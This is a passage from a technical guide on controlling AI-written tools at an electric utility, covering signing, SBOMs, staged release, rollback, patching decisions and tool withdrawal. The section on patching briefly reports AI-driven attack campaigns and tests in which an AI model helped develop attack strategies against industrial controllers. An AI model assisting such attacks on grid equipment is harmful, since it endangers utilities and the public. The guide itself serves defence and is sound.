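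To make a build reproducible, the utility has to keep the source code, because a coding agent given the same prompt again may write a different program. A reproducible build isn't evidence that the code is good, since code with a wrong threshold can also compile to identical files on two computers.

The engineer next computes the file's hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. The approver signs the hash, so the signature check at the substation can confirm that the installed file is the approved one. Neither the coding agent nor the engineer who directed it should have access to the signing key.

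#### The bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, including the libraries that its libraries depend on. When someone reports a flaw in a library, the utility can search its SBOMs to find every affected tool.

In 2026 CISA and its partners updated their minimum contents for a software bill of materials (SBOM), adding ten fields. These include a hash for each component, the SBOM author's signature, and whether the author produced the SBOM before, during or after the build. Every new build needs a new SBOM, in which the author must state what they don't know or are withholding.

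According to the guidance, a reader should be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the faulty component. That conclusion is risky with AI-written code, because functions that an agent copied from a library don't appear in the SBOM. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the new minimum doesn't cover how to confirm that a list is complete. For Tool A, the outage-report compiler, the reviewer should ask where any unusually polished block of code came from and record the answer.

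#### The baseline

The baseline records what the utility installed. For Tool C it should include the file's hash, the PLC's model and firmware, the compiler version, both voltage thresholds, the length of the discharge timer and every account that can load a program. NERC CIP doesn't require this baseline at a low-impact substation, but a monthly comparison against it takes only a few minutes per site because many PLCs let an engineer read the settings back.

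### What a simultaneous release does

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The affected devices included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. The Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* also lists emergency dispatch centres.

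CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a miscount. A definition in the software called for 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20. The tests and the first several updates used a wildcard for the 21st input, which allowed any value, so the software never tried to read it. The July 19 update was the first to require a particular value there, which made the software read past the end of its data and crash the computer. The update had passed CrowdStrike's automatic checker because the checker was also written for 21 inputs.

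A signature check would not have caught the fault, since the file was genuine. The earlier successful updates were weak evidence that this one was safe, because none had used the faulty part.

New settings for Tool C need to go through the same steps as new code. If a technician sets a threshold to 99% instead of 101%, the controller will switch the capacitor bank on and off all afternoon. A utility might let technicians change thresholds without a release because it considers them configuration data, not code, which is how CrowdStrike describes its update.

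CrowdStrike now releases such updates to a small group first and then to larger and larger groups, with a wait between them. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. About 99% of the affected software was back online by July 29, but staff had to restart many computers by hand. If a bad update stopped Tool C at 20 substations, and each repair took two hours including the drive, two technicians would need 20 hours.

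No electric utility had a physical impact that day and few had an IT impact, according to *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, Idaho National Laboratory, 2024), which gives no counts. A commentary on Energy Central credits utilities' refusal to accept automatic updates, and notes that CIP-007 required them to test such an update first. That explanation is plausible but untested. The commentary adds that control centres have fully redundant backups. Those would not have helped if the main and backup centres had installed the update at the same time, so a utility should update one and wait before updating the other.

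### One site, a way back and a person in charge

CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024) recommends a small first release, a gradual expansion and a way to halt it. The guide is mainly for software manufacturers, but CISA says many of its phases also apply to organisations' internal IT teams.

Once the utility has approved Tool C at 20 substations, it could install each new version at one site for two weeks, then at five sites for a month, and then everywhere. Suppose a new fault appears at any given site on one day in 100. If the days are independent, one site has only a 13% chance of revealing the fault in 14 days:

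1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.13

Five sites running for 30 days have a 78% chance, but the real chance may be lower because the sites share the same weather. A staged release limits how many sites fail together, but it doesn't replace the simulations.

#### Rollback

A rollback returns the system to its previous working version. The technician should bring the older signed file to the site and have already practised loading it on a spare PLC. Tool C's first release has no earlier version, so rolling it back means returning to the old controller or to manual switching.

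Loading a program can restart the PLC and erase the discharge timer. The technician should therefore open the breaker, confirm that no current is flowing to the bank, and wait five minutes before loading the program. If an older version contains the security flaw that the new one fixed, the utility has to isolate the controller while the older version runs.

#### Limits to watch

CISA recommends setting acceptable error rates in advance and writing down who responds when a system exceeds them. Tool C can provide a particularly useful measurement because each connection of the bank reveals the strength of the grid. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

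S ≈ Q/(ΔV/V)

If connecting the 60 MVAR bank raises the voltage by 2.6%, the short-circuit capacity is about 60/0.026, or 2,300 MVA, which is below the 2,500 MVA that the approval assumes. The approval then no longer applies, even though the program hasn't changed and the bank isn't yet switching back and forth. An alarm at 2.4%, the voltage step at 2,500 MVA, would warn the utility before the step reaches 3%, where the repeated switching starts. Other limits for Tool C could be four operations in a day and one minute without a report to SCADA.

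For Tool B, which drafts switching instructions, the utility can count the corrections second operators make. A rise suggests the tool has become worse. A fall to zero might mean that the tool has improved or that operators have stopped checking. The utility should be able to tell which by seeing whether operators catch the known errors in the practice drafts.

Each tool also needs a named owner who receives these alarms and can stop the tool without asking permission. A deputy should have the same authority, because faults can occur while the owner is away.

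### Changes that reopen the decision

Utilities usually ask whether a change could disrupt operations. Ampyx Cyber argues that for AI tools they should also ask whether the change expands what the tool can monitor, recommend or carry out. This question also applies to AI-written code, because a coding agent can add a new ability as easily as it can correct a column heading.

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
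|---|---|---|
| New permission | Tool A may now correct times in the outage management system | Classification, access tests and approval |
| New data connection | Tool B starts reading a contractor's work schedule | Network review, data checks and tests with late or missing data |
| New dependency | Tool A uses a new library to draw maps | SBOM, package checks and all existing tests |
| Regenerated code | The agent rewrites Tool C to add an alarm | Review, proof, simulation and hardware tests |
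| Removed human approval | Tool B sends its draft straight to SCADA | The whole decision, with Tool B as control software |

A new dependency can look harmless because the utility's own code barely changes. Ampyx Cyber reports that RubyGems, a package registry for the Ruby programming language, removed more than 500 malicious packages after a publishing campaign in May 2026. Researchers blamed AI agents, but RubyGems could not confirm that. Installing a package without checking it is dangerous whether or not an AI agent published it.

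Regenerated code is the change most specific to AI. If an engineer asks for one new alarm and the agent rewrites 300 of Tool C's 350 lines, the utility should treat the result as a new program or reject it. Changing even one character produces a completely different hash, so the reviewer needs a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code to tell a rewrite from a small correction.

Not every change needs the full process. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in Tool A's report title, a colleague can check the one changed line and rerun the tests. If a utility demanded a new assurance case for this, people would soon start making changes without telling anyone.

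### When the vendor changes the model

None of the three tools calls an AI model when it runs. If a tool calls a model over the internet, its behavior can change without a release whenever the vendor updates the model.

Suppose the utility adds such a model to Tool B so that planners can describe a job in ordinary language. The model turns the request into a form that names the equipment and the work, and Tool B's fixed rules then put the switching steps in order. The utility has to reopen the tool's approval because of this change. Engineers test the model on 300 past requests, and it sends 15 ambiguous ones back to the planner with a question. The approver accepts the tool for planned work.

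Three months later the vendor updates the model under the same name, and the new version tends to resolve ambiguities without asking. A planner asks to take "the north line" out of service for insulator repairs at a substation that has two north lines. The old version would have asked which one. The new version picks North 1, but the repairs are on North 2.

Tool B then drafts a correct sequence for the wrong line. The second operator compares every step with the live display and finds nothing wrong, because North 1's breaker is closed when the draft lists it as closed and opens on command. Someone can catch the error only by comparing the draft with the original work order. Otherwise, the crew's last protection is to test North 2 for voltage before grounding it.

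Tool B's hash, libraries, ports and accounts still match the baseline, and the SBOM wouldn't show the change either. CISA acknowledges that frequent changes make SBOMs harder to apply to online services, and its update adds no fields specifically for AI.

The utility's first defence is a contract that fixes a dated version of the model and requires notice before the vendor retires it. It should record the model's exact identifier and the test results for that version. It can also run a fixed set of requests every morning. If an update makes the model mishandle 5% of requests, a set of 60 representative ones has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure:

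1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The test set should include many ambiguous requests, because clear ones would not have revealed the problem with the north line. When the vendor changes the model, the utility should switch the feature off and rerun the 300 requests before switching it back on.

Operators also need a way to work without the model. A form with a list of lines would be enough here and would have prevented the mistake, so the utility might reasonably decide that it never needed the model.

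### The patching dilemma

A security patch also changes an approved system. Installing it without testing may stop the equipment, but waiting leaves a known flaw unfixed, and AI is making that delay more dangerous.

#### How fast attackers and owners move

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* describes an alert that CISA published on November 30, 2026, about five attack tools in which AI agents carry out parts of a break-in. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving them, some in critical infrastructure. It said the tools make attacks faster and more numerous but don't change attackers' tactics or the kinds of flaw they use. Microsoft reported that one group attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations, at 2,900 attempts a minute, and sometimes gained privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours.

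That case involved office and cloud accounts, but attackers have also used AI against controllers. In August, CISA and the FBI warned of an AI-backed campaign against Siemens S7 controllers in several industries, including energy (Jones, 2026, *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn*). Two weeks later, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described tests in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against PLCs.

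Some of the most dramatic figures come from companies that sell a remedy. POWER Magazine's *Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic and several of its project partners sell AI or security products. According to POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), AI can exploit a vulnerability in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover. Siemens Energy, which sells industrial cybersecurity, contributed that article.

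The months in that comparison are the time organisations took to recover after detecting an attack, not the time they took to patch. The average was seven months in Siemens Energy's *Overexposed and underprepared*, a survey of 1,702 practitioners. Only about 5% of the people invited gave usable answers, and those with bad experiences may have been keener to reply.

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures aren't specific to OT, where POWER Magazine puts the gap at months or years but offers no measurements. Still, the two speeds differ so much that the exact figures hardly affect the decision.

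#### AI-written patches

AI can write patches as well as find flaws. According to POWER Magazine, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains part of the Linux operating system, was sceptical at first but now accepts that some AI-generated patches have been good. His view is credible because he reviews such patches himself, but it doesn't establish how often they are good. The magazine suggests that AI could greatly shorten the wait for power-sector software.

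AI could shorten the delay in patching where a vendor is slow to write the fix. But writing the fix is often a small part of the delay, and finishing it sooner doesn't bring forward the next maintenance window or provide a test laboratory. A vendor might also use AI to run more tests, which would help more.

The utility is its own vendor for Tool C, so an agent could propose a fix within minutes. The engineer should ask for the smallest possible change, rerun the proof and simulations the same day, and then test the file on a spare PLC. An emergency approval could allow the new version at one site for 30 days and should then lapse automatically unless someone has completed the full review.

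#### Patch now, isolate or replace

In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to rank software flaws by whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, are already using the flaw, can automate the attack, and would gain control of the system. If all four are true, the agency must fix the flaw within three days. Utilities don't have to follow the order. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix that quickly, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that agencies can meet them.

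Ampyx Cyber observes that exposure is the only one of the four that an owner controls, which is the best argument for isolating a controller first. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance per month of exploiting a flaw in Tool C's PLC while it is exposed, the vendor needs three months to test a patch, and the untested patch has a 5% chance of disabling the controller. These are invented figures, but they allow a comparison:

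| Choice | Chance of serious trouble over three months |
|---|---|
| Leave it exposed and wait | 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 6% |
| Install the untested patch now | 5%, if the patch removes the flaw |
| Isolate it, blocking nine-tenths of the attacks, and wait | About 0.6% |

Isolation is clearly the best option here, and the utility can do it in an afternoon by closing a remote connection. But this result depends on how much access isolation blocks. The attackers in the Polish incident reached a heat plant through a cellular network that its owner hadn't considered, and a similar route here would make the 0.6% figure far too low. Isolation also has a drawback if it stops the control centre from monitoring the substation.

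Patching at once is better for a firewall or VPN device that faces the internet. The utility can't isolate the device without defeating its purpose, and a failed patch locks out remote staff but doesn't normally stop the equipment behind it. The technician should have the old version ready to reinstall and a colleague on site.

Replacing the controller makes sense when the vendor no longer issues patches, or when temporary isolation has lasted so long that people have started making exceptions. Replacement removes the old flaw and may add features such as signature checks. It also takes the longest, and the utility still has to isolate the old controller in the meantime. Tool C would need new hardware tests and a new approval, because another PLC may store numbers differently.

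### Tools nobody looks after

Suppose the outage coordinator who built Tool A leaves, and the utility closes their accounts that day. If Tool A ran under one of those accounts, it stops, perhaps a week before a report is due. If it has its own account, it keeps running, and its alarms go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The second case is worse because if the regulator changes its definition of an outage, nobody notices that the tool still uses the old one. The staff-departure checklist should therefore cover tool ownership, and a tool's approval should lapse after a year unless its current owner renews it.

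A new owner must also be able to explain the code without asking a model. One test is to give them a copy of Tool C with a planted fault, such as a discharge timer that starts too early, and ask them to find the fault and predict what the bank would do. If nobody at the utility can do this, one of the grounds for approving the program no longer holds, even though the program still works.

Operators also need to keep up their skills. Each quarter, the utility could time them writing a switching order by hand and have an experienced colleague check it for dangerous steps. If operators can no longer write orders safely, the utility should restrict Tool B to simple jobs until they have practised. Withdrawing it immediately would force them to write every order by hand before they could do so safely.

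### When to withdraw a tool and how to work without it

Before anyone depends on the tool, the owner should write into its approval the signs that would justify withdrawing it, because agreeing on them during a storm is much harder.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Tool C tries to reconnect a charged bank, even if the blocking device stops it | Take it out of automatic service at every site |
| The installed file or settings don't match the baseline | Stop the tool and investigate possible tampering |
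| Tool B drafts a dangerous step in real use | Stop using it and check all unfinished drafts |
| Tool A tries to contact an unapproved address | Disconnect it and keep its logs |
| The tool has no owner, or nobody can explain it | Set a short deadline to find one, then withdraw it |
| A serious flaw has no patch, and isolation isn't practical | Replace it, and work manually until then |

To turn off Tool C, the control centre first blocks automatic switching without opening the breaker, because the grid may need the capacitor bank then. An operator checks the position contact, the current to the bank and the voltage. If the bank is connected and the voltage is acceptable, the operator leaves it connected. From then on, the operator connects the bank when the voltage falls to 98% of nominal and disconnects it when the voltage rises to 101%, following a printed instruction that includes the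 five-minute wait. The protective relays and the blocking device stay in service. One operator can manage one bank this way, but 20 banks on a hot afternoon would need more staff, so the utility should know beforehand whom to call.

With Tool B, the dangerous moment is halfway through a job. Work stops at the next safe point, the crew stays clear of the equipment, and two operators confirm the position of every device from the live display and by telephone with the site. They then write a new order by hand for the remaining steps, rather than simply finishing the draft or reversing the steps already taken.

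For Tool A, staff return to the previous spreadsheet. They also recalculate the reports filed since the last version known to be correct, because stopping the tool doesn't correct figures the regulator already has.

After withdrawing a tool for good, the utility closes the tool's accounts, revokes its keys and removes its firewall rules and data exports. Someone should then try the old connections to make sure they fail, since attackers got into Colonial Pipeline through a forgotten VPN account. The utility keeps the code, the signed file and the approval record in case an investigator needs them.
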